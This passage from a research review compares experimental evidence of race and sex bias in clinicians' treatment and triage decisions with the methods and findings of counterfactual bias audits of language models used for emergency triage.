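Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues (2021), in *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, ran a similar test online with 840 clinicians. Only two actors played the patient, a White man and a Black woman, so the results can't separate the effect of race from that of sex, or either one from the effect of the individual actor. Clinicians estimated the patient's risk of a serious heart problem in the next 30 days, then chose among four treatments. Their risk estimates were about equally accurate for the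 two patients, but they chose the treatment that guidelines recommend, referral to an emergency department, in 22% of responses for the man and 14% for the woman.

Both numbers are low. Nearly four in five clinicians made the wrong choice even for the White man, so the error rate was far larger than the gap between the two numbers.

The gap also changed when clinicians could see their peers' estimates. Some clinicians watched the video twice more and saw the average risk estimate of their contacts in an anonymous network. Among them, the share who referred the Black woman rose from 14% to 27%, and the final difference between the patients was no longer statistically significant. Clinicians who watched again alone still showed a gap. The human baseline may therefore depend on whether clinicians can consult each other. The pattern also reversed in a 2025 trial of clinicians working with a model,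 which a later section describes.

### Bias scores and false beliefs

Two other well-known experiments examined which clinicians treat patients differently depending on the patient's identity. They are often cited as evidence that clinicians do so on average, which is a separate claim.

*Implicit Bias among Physicians and its Prediction of Thrombolysis Decisions* (Green, Carney and colleagues, 2007) gave 287 resident physicians a written emergency case in which the patient was randomly described as Black or White. The residents decided whether to give thrombolysis, which dissolves blood clots. They also took the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task in which people get a pro-White score if they pair pleasant words with White faces faster than with Black faces. Residents with higher pro-White scores were more likely to treat White patients and less likely to treat Black patients.

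The link between residents' scores and their treatment decisions is weak evidence about the average gap in treatment between White and Black patients. For example, if residents with high scores treated 60% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, and an equal number with low scores did the reverse, the scores would predict decisions even though the residents as a whole treated 55% of each group.

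In *Response to Dawson and Arkes* (2009), Green, Carney and Banaji wrote that the role of race in recommending thrombolysis was not their concern, and that they had made no causal claim. They also rejected their critics' suggestion to examine what doctors did at specific bias scores. This may be a fair defense of a correlation, but an auditor looking for a human baseline needs the treatment rates at those scores.

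Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, studied 222 White medical students and residents, only 28 of them residents. Each participant read about two patients, one with an ankle fracture and one with a kidney stone. A name and a stated race identified one patient as Black and the other as White. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a drug. They then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of them false, such as the claim that Black people have thicker skin.

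About half the participants thought at least one false statement was possibly, probably or definitely true. Those who endorsed more of them rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's, and were about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend the right drug for the Black patient. Participants who endorsed few false statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, with no detectable difference in their treatment recommendations. Across the whole sample, the patient's race had no significant effect on either measure.

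So the common summary that medical trainees underrate Black patients' pain is true of only some of these trainees. The experiment also can't show that false beliefs caused the difference, because the researchers randomized the patients and not the beliefs. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012), which reports an earlier set of experiments, does suggest an average effect. Participants, including registered nurses and nursing students, assumed that Black people feel less pain than White people, though this assumption would not necessarily change a triage decision.

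Reviews of research on implicit bias give less support than the famous examples to the idea that clinicians' bias affects care. *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Physician Implicit Racial Bias* (Dehon, Weiss and colleagues, 2017) covered nine studies with 1,910 participants. Pro-White scores were common, but only two studies linked them to decisions, and the reviewers rated that evidence as low in quality. *A decade of studying implicit racial/ethnic bias in healthcare providers* found a more even split. Eight studies found no significant link between implicit bias and patient care, while six found that higher bias went with disparities in areas such as treatment recommendations, pain management and empathy.

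These reviews test whether clinicians' IAT scores predict their decisions. They don't show that the decisions are unbiased, although people sometimes use them to argue this. If every doctor undertreated Black patients by the same amount, IAT scores would not predict who undertreated them more, but the bias would still be there. The studies that Dehon and colleagues reviewed had about 210 participants on average, so some may also have been too small to detect a real link. *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals*, a 2023 review, however, concludes that unconscious bias persists and influences treatment recommendations. The disagreement is hard to settle by counting studies, because a small study with no significant result counts as much as a large one.

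### Experiments that found no bias against Black patients

Experiments that directly compare decisions for Black and White patients give better evidence against an average effect. In the largest one here, *Racial, Gender, and Socioeconomic Status Bias in Senior Medical Student Clinical Decision-Making*, Williams, Romney and colleagues (2015) surveyed 4,603 final-year students at 84 US medical schools. The students chose between a procedure and a clinically equivalent alternative for patients with heart problems. They chose the procedure for 43.9% of Black patients and 42.0% of White patients, a small but statistically significant difference, and about equally often for men and women.

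Williams and colleagues also found that students recommended procedures about seven percentage points more often for patients with the highest-status jobs than for those with the lowest. But each case always gave the patient the same job, so the gap could reflect the cases' medical details. The results for race and sex are more trustworthy because only those two traits varied within a case.

The students were near the end of their training and had little experience of practicing alone, so they may not represent doctors or triage nurses. Experiments with experienced clinicians have also produced null results. *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals*, a systematic review, includes an experiment in which patient race alone had no significant effect on 382 internists' decisions about opioid treatment. In *Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias*, a small pilot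 study on pain care for children, the race of virtual patients did not detectably change how clinicians rated treatment plans.

A patient's race seems to affect clinicians' decisions in some cases and not in others. The chest-pain experiments give the strongest evidence of an effect, but even their results vary with the decision and the participants.

### How far the answers carry over to real patients

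Clinicians in these experiments know that someone is studying their decisions, even if they don't know why. Schulman and colleagues told physicians only that the study was about clinical decision making, and showed each of them one patient. Hoffman and colleagues showed each participant a Black patient and a White patient, one after the other, which made the purpose easier to guess. They suggest that some participants may have rated the Black patient's pain higher to compensate for known disparities. Williams and colleagues tried to hide their purpose by mixing three heart cases with five unrelated ones.

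A more thorough solution is to send actors to real appointments. In *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues (2021) analyzed an experiment in which Black and White actors visited 96 physicians unannounced and reported severe bone pain from lung cancer. To the physicians, the actors looked like ordinary patients. This would be difficult to repeat in triage, because an actor with convincing chest pain could take a bed from someone who needed it.

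Low response rates also limit how well the results generalize. Only 24% of the nurses invited to the 2026 triage experiment took part, and about a quarter of those who did had never worked in triage. The response rate in the student survey was 40%. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among the people who answer, but it doesn't make them representative. Nurses interested in fairness may be more willing to complete a survey about triage, and overworked nurses less willing.

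Conditions in these experiments are also calmer than in a crowded emergency department. Centola and colleagues gave clinicians two minutes for each response and paid $30 only to those whose final answer followed the guidelines. A triage nurse may have a full waiting room, constant interruptions and no reward for a careful answer. If people rely more on stereotypes when they are rushed, these experiments will underestimate the bias in real triage.

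These experiments could also overestimate bias in practice. A nurse learns much more from a real patient than from a short film, and the extra detail may leave less room for assumptions about race. Researchers also often choose cases that make an effect easier to find. Green and colleagues made their case ambiguous on purpose, and Williams and colleagues told students that both options were appropriate so that they would have to rely on something other than medicine. By contrast, if a patient has stopped breathing, a nurse will choose level 1 whatever the patient's race. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how many difficult cases the researchers include.

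Publication bias may also inflate the published gaps. Suppose clinicians' true gap is three percentage points, and a small experiment can only detect gaps of seven or more. Every such experiment that finds a significant gap will then overestimate the true gap at least twofold. If the others are never published, readers will see only the exaggerated figures. Journals did publish the null results above, but nobody knows how many similar experiments went unpublished.

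### Why these experiments resemble model audits

Despite these problems, identity-swapping experiments resemble counterfactual audits of models much more closely than hospital records do. The experiments and audits both hold the medical facts fixed, whereas a gap in hospital records also includes any differences in how ill the patients were. Comparing a model's audit with a hospital's records could therefore make the model look less biased than the nurses even if both would treat identical cases the same way.

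Researchers can also give models the same material as people. For example, *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) compared language models with a human baseline on pain ratings.

An auditor can give a model both versions of a case in separate sessions, and nothing from the first carries over to the second. A nurse who saw the same chest pain twice, once with a Black actor and once with a White actor, would notice. Most experiments on clinicians therefore show each version to different people and measure only the net gap, the difference in percentage points between how often the two groups of patients get the worse decision. If race led nurses to rate ten Black patients as less urgent and ten other Black patients as more urgent, the net gap would be zero and the experiment would miss all 20 changes.

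The next table gives the gap between White and Black patients in five of the experiments.

| Experiment | Decision counted | White patients | Black patients | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* | Undertriage | 18% | 22% | 4 |
| Chest-pain triage with images (2023) | Two most urgent levels | 58% | 47% | 11 |
| Schulman and colleagues | Referral for catheterization | 90.6% | 84.7% | 6 |
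| Centola and colleagues | Referral to emergency department | 22% (man) | 14% (woman) | 8 |
| Williams and colleagues | Heart procedure | 42.0% | 43.9% | 2, in the other direction |

Only the first two rows concern triage, and only the first uses the ESI. A model audited on different cases could have a smaller gap than any of these groups of clinicians because its cases were clearer. The response of a nurse or a model could also depend on how the patient's identity is conveyed. A nurse who watches a film sees a face and hears a voice, while a model given a written case may get only a name or the word "Black".

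## How counterfactual audits of models work

In a counterfactual audit, an auditor gives a model the same case twice and changes only the patient's identity. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested language models on pairs such as Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, and DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same symptoms and vital signs. If a model gives Keisha triage level 3 and DeShawn level 2, its answer has flipped. A flip does not prove bias, because models also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the patient.

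### Choosing the cases

Some auditors build cases from real records. Young and Matthews made 9,368 cases from visits to a Boston emergency department. They took each patient's age, sex, race, complaint, vital signs and medications from the records and added invented first names. They balanced the sample across triage levels and types of complaint, so 16.8% of the cases were level 1, compared with 5.9% of the hospital's visits. Balancing gives enough cases to study each type, but the overall results don't show how many real patients a model would affect.

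Other auditors write the cases themselves, which can introduce flaws into the test. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) first tried cases that included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. When they asked four models how severe the pain was, two copied that number every time. A model can't show bias on a question if the case contains the answer, so the researchers removed the ratings before the main test.

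The auditor also has to exclude cases where a patient's identity should affect the model's output. For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews removed obstetric visits and made no sex-swapped versions of another 22 cases, such as prostate and ovarian complaints. This rule excludes impossible patients, but not cases where sex only changes the odds of an illness. Chest pain cases were kept, for example. Because men have a higher rate of heart disease, a change in the model's output after a sex swap is harder to call bias in those cases than in a case of a sprained ankle.

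Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, suggest a partial solution. Before running the audit, they list which differences a clinician could defend for each trait and each decision, so auditors can't wait until they see a result to decide whether it is defensible. The list would need many entries for age, because, for example, a fall is more dangerous at 80 than at 20. Young and Matthews avoid the problem by keeping age the same within each pair.

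Facts about a patient's circumstances raise the same question. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one phrase at a time to children's emergency cases, mentioning, for example, a need for an interpreter, a lack of insurance or arrival by ambulance. A model that treats arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency may be reasoning well, but using insurance status in the same way is much harder to defend.

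### Changing one thing

Changing only one attribute of a patient is hard. The main swap in *EQUITRIAGE* changes the patient's stated sex and first name together, so either could cause a change in the model's output. Both names come from the same racial group, so the swap doesn't also change the patient's apparent race, as replacing Keisha with Greg would.

Aljohani and colleagues compare each case with an added phrase to the same case without it. But any extra phrase might affect a model's answer, so if adding "Black" changes the triage level, the auditor also needs to know what adding "White" does. Bellibatlu and colleagues designed further controls that add a sham attribute or a rare word, to show how much wording alone changes a model's answer.

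A small unintended difference between prompts can be mistaken for an effect of the patient's identity. In a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a model changed its advice about caution with controlled drugs in three of four cases when the patient became a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. However, the model had declined the original prompt for the comparison patient, and the researchers had sent it again with extra wording saying the cases were synthetic. The two prompts therefore differed in more than identity, and the researchers discarded the result.

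### Measuring random variation

A language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates. The same prompt can therefore produce level 2 on one run and level 3 on the next.

Fixing the seed, the number that starts a model's random choices, can limit random variation. In the pain audit, Young and Matthews gave both versions of each case the same seed where they could. This helped with some models, but in 11 of the 22 setups that accepted a seed, flips were about as common with matching seeds as with different ones.

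Another option is to set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, to zero, so that it should always pick the likeliest word. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that three of four models on their own computer never changed an answer at this setting, but a model on an outside company's servers still changed its answer in 2.3% of comparisons. Servers process many requests together, which can alter tiny rounding errors in the calculation and change which word ranks first when two are nearly tied. If a hospital runs its model with some randomness, the auditor should test it that way instead of at temperature zero.

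Since neither setting reliably removes the noise, auditors need to measure it. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 16 cases ten times with nothing changed and compared every pair of runs of the same case. Their main model gave different answers in 8.7% of pairs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no stated criteria.

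Across six models, the overall noise rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it. An auditor therefore can't use another model's noise rate. Sixteen cases are too few to estimate the rate for each decision precisely, but the gap between the highest and lowest overall rates is too large to be due to sampling chance.

The noise came from a minority of difficult decisions. The main model gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. An audit with more borderline cases will therefore show more flips, even if identity has no effect.

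### Four measures

Suppose an auditor has N pairs, each with a woman's version and a man's version of one case. Let W be the number of pairs in which the woman gets the less urgent level, and M the number in which the man does. The auditor also reruns R unchanged prompts, and D of them give a different answer. Then:

Flip rate = (W + M) / N

Directional ratio = W / M

Net gap = (W − M) / N

Noise floor = D / R

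In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 pairs, the answer flips in 120. Of these, the woman gets the less urgent level in 75 and the man in 45. The flip rate is 12%, the directional ratio is 75 / 45 = 1.67, and the net gap is (75 − 45) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points. When the auditor reruns 1,000 unchanged prompts, 80 answers change, so the noise floor is 8%.

We would expect about 80 of the 120 flips even if nobody had changed the patient's sex, so reporting that the model "changes its triage decision for 12% of patients because of their sex" would overstate the bias.

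The direction of the flips is more informative. Random changes should favor men and women equally often, so if sex had no effect, we would expect about 60 flips each way. A split at least as uneven as 75 to 45 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, which is good evidence that sex affects this model's output. The true net gap is plausibly between about 1 and 5 percentage points.

Noise pulls the directional ratio toward 1. The next table assumes that sex causes 40 flips, 35 against women and 5 against men, and adds different numbers of random flips, half against each sex.

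| Random flips | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Flip rate | Directional ratio | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 5 | 4% | 7.00 | 3 points |
| 80 | 75 | 45 | 12% | 1.67 | 3 points |
| 400 | 235 | 205 | 44% | 1.15 | 3 points |

Sex has the same effect in every row, but the first model looks far more biased than the last when measured by the ratio, and less biased when measured by the flip rate. Only the net gap is the same in every row. Most experiments on clinicians also produce a net gap, so it is the best measure for comparing models with people.

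Biases in opposite directions cancel out in the net gap, so auditors can also calculate it separately for each complaint. The net gap counts a change from level 2 to level 5 the same as a change from 2 to 3, so Aljohani and colleagues also report the mean shift, the average number of levels by which the answer moves.

### Why a low flip rate is not reassuring

A flip rate no higher than the noise floor might seem to show that a model is fair. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why it doesn't. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to give a patient level 1 or 2, the expected flip rate on a case is

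flip rate = noise floor + d²

where d is how much the change of identity alters the probability of a "yes", and the noise floor is the average for the two versions.

Suppose a model rates a borderline case urgent 50% of the time when the patient is a man and 40% of the time when the patient is a woman. The noise floor, the average rate at which two runs on the same patient disagree, is 49%. The difference between the two urgent rates, d, is 0.1, so changing the patient's identity adds only d², or one percentage point, and the expected flip rate is 50%. An auditor who compared the flip rate with the noise floor would conclude that nothing was wrong. But the woman would get the less urgent rating in 30% of pairs and the man in 20%, a net gap of 10 points.

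Fixed thresholds for flip rates are therefore risky. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews attribute rates below 5% to chance and treat rates above 15% as systematic bias. They ran their models at temperature zero and measured a noise floor of only 0.4% for one of them, though on a different company's servers from the main test. Another model flipped on 12.0% of pairs that differed in sex and name. It flipped almost as often, on 11.9% of pairs, when they removed sex, name and age so that the two texts were identical. Most of that model's flips were probably noise, although they leaned against women only when the pairs differed in sex and name.

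### Zero means no change

Under all these measures of bias, the ideal is to give the same answer when only identity changes, so a perfect score is a net gap of zero, whatever clinicians do. Young and Matthews note that the flip rate therefore does not inherit human bias, but that their accuracy figures can, because they compare the models with nurses' decisions.

A counterfactual audit can't show whether a model is less biased than the nurses it might replace. The invented model's 3-point gap fails the ideal standard. It might pass the human-baseline standard, since clinicians in the 2023 chest-pain experiment had a 13-point gap between the sexes. But clinicians might have had a much smaller gap on the auditor's 1,000 cases, and the auditor would have to give them those cases to find out.

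A flip also doesn't show which answer was wrong. If a model gives a man level 2 and a woman level 3, it may have undertriaged the woman or given the man too urgent a level. *EQUITRIAGE* calls any flip to a less urgent level "undertriage", a looser use of the term than in studies of hospital records.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Auditors often test several groups, models and decisions at once. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planned 36 comparisons. If identity had no effect in any of them, testing each at the usual 5% error rate would still produce about two false positives on average.

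The Holm correction requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. In the pain audit, one model rated Hispanic women's pain slightly higher than White men's, with a p-value of 0.015. The researchers had compared seven identities with White men, and correcting for all seven raised the p-value to 0.10, which is no longer convincing. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Vohra and Ravikiran used, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences an auditor reports.

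Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small real effects harder to detect, and rerunning the same few cases doesn't solve the problem. Young and Matthews point out that with six cases, the p-value can't fall below 2/64, or about 0.03, even if every case differs in the same direction. That is too high to stay significant after a correction for seven comparisons, so they relied mainly on a second set of 50 cases.

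### Labels, names and other cues

An auditor can state a patient's race or imply it with a name. A label such as "Black man" is unambiguous, but it may trigger the model's training to be careful about race. A name is less obvious and closer to what appears in real notes, but names also suggest social class, and the model may not associate a name with a race.

The choice of demographic cue can change an audit's result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, pay and the law. In one request, the user asked whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. The researchers conveyed the user's race through a label, a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation, and chose questions whose answers shouldn't depend on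 race or sex.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues for race gave results in opposite directions, and the same was true for sex. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues in about 32% of the tests for race and 23% for sex.

With millions of prompts, even a tiny difference can count as a reversal, so these reversals are less alarming than they sound. The dialect test compared African American English with standard English, so the models may have reacted to informal wording. None of the requests involved triage. The study is still a strong reason not to base a conclusion about race on a single cue.

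Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users from a label 99% of the time, but from a name only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. If an audit that uses names finds no bias, the reason may be that the model didn't infer the patient's race from the names. But a model's guesses don't fully show whether a cue affects its advice. One model never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect affected its advice more than it affected the other two models' advice.

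Auditors who use names need several for each group. The pain audit had two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On average, one model rated the pain of the other identities 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit would have suggested a small bias against White men, even though most of the difference came from his name.

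Removing names and labels doesn't always hide a patient's identity. Young and Matthews cite research by Ethan Zhang which found that medication names and the phrasing of complaints can reveal demographic information to a triage model. For example, a contraceptive pill on a medication list suggests that the patient is a woman. If an auditor changes the first line of the case to "male" but leaves the pill on the list, the model gets contradictory clues, and the audit becomes a weaker test of the effect of sex.

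A good result does not rule out bias. As Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge, a model may ignore an explicit label for race or sex but still respond to indirect clues in real notes.

### Rating, ranking and other formats

A model's bias may also depend on how the question is asked. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and triage. They queried five models 40,726 times, using applications and patient cases that were identical except for the name. Each query asked the model to rate one application or case, make a yes-or-no decision about it, or rank four together.

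The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. List order had a clearer effect, with candidates ranked 0.11 of a place better when they were listed first. This was about twice the largest effect of race, but the study was not precise enough to show that order matters more. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) also describes model rankings as sensitive to list order, list length and prompt framing. Auditors who use rankings therefore need to put each group in each position equally often. ESI audits avoid this problem by asking about one patient at a time, but a hospital that used a model to choose the next patient for a bed would need to test ranking as well.

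Side-by-side comparisons can also make the purpose of the test obvious. When four candidates differed only in race, the models ranked them as equal every time. They did the same when candidates differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties were not specific to race. When asked what the requests were for, the models described them as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings only by hiding the comparison among stronger and weaker candidates.

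The answers a model is allowed to give can affect an audit's result. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes an audit that found no effect of identity partly because the model could answer "don't know". Another audit found that removing this option replaced the "don't know" answers with confident stereotypes. An ESI audit normally requires a model to choose a level, as a triage nurse must.

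### No detected difference is not equivalence

An audit can fail to find bias because there is none or because the audit was too small to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to rule out a penalty of 0.067 of a place in their rankings. After they added more data for hiring, they could exclude any penalty above 0.052, so the hiring result is reassuring. For triage, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more, so they could not exclude a penalty of 0.067, and the lack of a significant result is little evidence for or against bias.

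They also checked their method by adding bias to the triage rankings. When they added a gap of 0.50 places, the analysis estimated 0.48. When they added 0.10, it estimated 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to distinguish the gap from zero. This kind of check shows how much bias an audit would miss.

An auditor needs an equivalence test to show that two groups get nearly the same treatment. The auditor decides in advance on the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the true difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the two groups' treatment counts as equivalent.

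In the pain audit, the researchers could rule out differences in rated severity larger than one point on the ten-point scale. For decisions about strong opioids, they detected no differences, but with the six written cases they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

An equivalence test can pass a biased model if its margin is too wide. For the invented model with a net gap of 3 points, the 90% range runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points, so the model would pass with a margin of 5 points despite good evidence that it treats women worse. Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point because it is half the change in pain that is clinically important for patients with chronic pain, but they admit that this margin is generous for measuring bias between groups.

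No audit can prove that a gap is exactly zero, so even when an audit compares a model with the ideal, someone has to decide how large a gap to tolerate. If a hospital sets this margin at the gap its own nurses show, the audit also compares the model with humans.

### Whether race can be swapped

Under the original idea of counterfactual fairness, a decision is fair to a Black patient if it would have been the same had that patient belonged to another group. Critics can object that no audit tests this, because race can't be changed while the rest of a person's life stays the same. It affects where people live, how others treat them and what medical care they get. If a Black man with untreated high blood pressure had been White all his life, he might have had a regular doctor and normal blood pressure. Replacing "Black" with "White" in his notes doesn't describe that person, because the notes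 still record untreated high blood pressure.

The usual reply is that the audit measures only how the model responds to a cue. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe their own swaps as a test of whether the answer stays the same when the descriptor changes. Tonneau and colleagues go further and argue that apparent effects of race in language models are better understood as responses to particular signals, such as a name or a dialect.

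This reply is convincing when an audit finds a consistent difference. If a model rates the same chest pain as less urgent because the notes say "Black", it is treating equal cases unequally, and we don't need to imagine the patient's life as a White man to see the problem. The reply gives much less support to a claim that a model is fair. A model could ignore the word "Black" and still miss more Black patients because their oximeter readings are inaccurate.

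## What counterfactual audits of models have found

Counterfactual audits have found no consistent bias in language models. In adult triage, some models assigned women less urgent triage levels than men with identical symptoms. Several older models tended to favor women and Black patients instead, and a recent audit of pain care found almost no effect of race or sex. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the audits tested different decisions and some could detect much smaller gaps than others.

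### Women and men in adult triage

For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews gave five models 9,368 cases they had built from Boston records and 9,346 copies with the patient's sex and first name swapped. They used four prompts and got 374,275 answers in all. The table shows the results for the ordinary prompt. A directional ratio above 1 means the woman got the less urgent level more often than the man. The net gaps follow from the flip rates and ratios, and a positive number means a gap against women.

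| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate with identical texts | Directional ratio | Net gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

The identical texts come from a "blind" prompt that omits the patient's name, sex and age. A case may be harder to judge without the patient's age, so these texts give only a rough noise floor for the ordinary prompt. They still suggest that noise caused most of the flips in DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron.

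Nemotron's flip rate of 43.8% is the most alarming number in the audit but one of the least informative, because the model's net gap was under two points, against men. Gemini had a gap of nearly the same size against women, with about a quarter as many flips. DeepSeek showed the clearest bias, with a net gap plausibly between 3.7 and 5.0 points. The gaps for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral could be due to chance.

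Young and Matthews describe their results as much larger than those of a French study, in which a model rated patients' conditions as less severe about 2.1% more often when the text described the patients as women. But they compare directional ratios with a percentage. If the French figure is a difference in percentage points, it falls between the net gaps for Gemini and DeepSeek.

In both of those models, the skew against women was largest for chest pain. Among DeepSeek's flips on these cases, the woman got the less urgent level 91 times and the man 10 times. Clinicians in the 2023 chest-pain experiment showed a skew in the same direction. Men have a higher rate of heart disease, so it is hard to say how much of either gap is bias. That difference is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's neurological cases, where the ratio was 3.88.

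The net gaps also varied with age. GPT-4.1-Nano had a net gap of about 1 point against men under 45 and 2.4 points against women aged 65 and over. Gemini showed a similar pattern. Young and Matthews call this the reverse of human bias, because young women hospitalized with heart attacks die at more than twice the rate of young men, a difference that disappears with age. The contrast with humans is speculative, because death rates are a poor guide to how nurses triage women.

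The models were also inaccurate, matching the nurse's level in only 35% to 44% of cases. Nurses put 16.8% of the cases in level 1, while Gemini, the most accurate model, put 1.6% there. The nurses' levels contain mistakes too, but almost never assigning level 1 is a more urgent problem than a two-point gap between the sexes.

### Whether the name or the stated sex matters

Young and Matthews then changed the name and the stated sex separately in the two models that leaned against women. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.57 when they changed only the stated sex and 1.02 when they changed only the name, to another of the same sex and race. DeepSeek therefore seems to respond mainly to the stated sex, but the ratio was higher, at 2.15, when both changed, which suggests that a matching name strengthens the effect.

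Gemini showed no bias against women when only one of the two details changed, and Young and Matthews conclude that its bias comes from the combination. This result is hard to interpret because changing one detail flipped 18% to 19% of Gemini's answers, while changing both flipped only 11.7%. The follow-up tests also ran on a different company's servers from the main test, so the change of service may explain part of the contrast.

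The researchers also removed the name and sex but kept the age. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.25, which they take as evidence that age accounts for some of the bias. Age is unlikely to explain this, because both versions of a case give the same age. Once the name and sex are gone, the two texts are identical, so neither sex can do worse. The ratio seems to come from comparing each original case with its stripped version, which measures the effect of removing the name and sex.

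### Why a calibration check missed the gap

DeepSeek had the largest net gap but looked fair by another measure, calibration between the sexes. For each triage level the models assigned, Young and Matthews compared the shares of women and men whose real visits had ended in admission, transfer or death. The largest difference for DeepSeek was 1.3 percentage points, which tied with Gemini for the lowest of the five models and was well under the 3-point limit they had set in advance.

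For example, suppose a model puts 500 men in level 2, of whom 58% need admission, and 500 in level 3, of whom 43% do. It gives 1,000 women with the same illnesses the same levels, except that it puts 40 borderline women in level 3 instead of level 2. Half of those 40 need admission.

Women at level 2: (290 − 20) / (500 − 40) = 58.7% need admission

Women at level 3: (215 + 20) / (500 + 40) = 43.5% need admission

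The model has given 4% of women a less urgent level because of their sex, yet the admission rates for men and women differ by less than one percentage point at each level, so a hospital that checked only calibration would not notice the bias. It would also miss it by comparing the shares of women and men in levels 1 and 2, since DeepSeek's difference on that measure was 2.4 points, below the researchers' limit of 5.

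### Race, housing and income

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known audit of emergency decisions in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient identities, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans for patients with high incomes.

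According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the researchers compared each model's answers with a baseline derived from physicians and with the model's own answer to a version of the case that didn't identify the patient. The physicians' baseline indicates what care a case needed, but it doesn't measure physicians' bias, which would require seeing whether their answers changed with the patient's identity.

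This matters for the audit's most quoted result, that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* presents this as a comparison with other groups, but the original abstract compares the recommendations with what was clinically indicated. A model that recommended too many assessments for everyone would also do badly by that standard. Comparison with the control version is better evidence that identity caused the difference.

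An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the effects on triage were much smaller. It used 500 synthetic cases and 23 identities, and asked nine models whether each patient was urgent or non-urgent. Across the models, Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients scored 0.015 to 0.018 higher for urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two extra urgent ratings per hundred patients. When the models were tested individually, only two showed significant differences in triage, while all nine did in mental health assessments.

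In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) examined sex and race together and found larger effects. They took a public sample of records from the same Boston hospital and made 12 versions of each case, covering two sexes and six racial groups. The table gives the average triage level for some of the models and groups, where a lower number is more urgent.

| Model | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
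|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.05 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 2.58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 2.33 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 2.52 |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.02 |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 |

The first three models rated women as more urgent than men overall, and Black patients as more urgent than White patients of the same sex. GPT-4o mini rated Black men 0.46 of a level more urgent than White men. By contrast, nurses in the 2022 hospital study by Joseph and colleagues rated Black patients with chest pain 0.16 of a level less urgent than White patients. GPT-4o's ratings did not differ significantly by sex, and o3-mini's did not differ significantly by sex or race.

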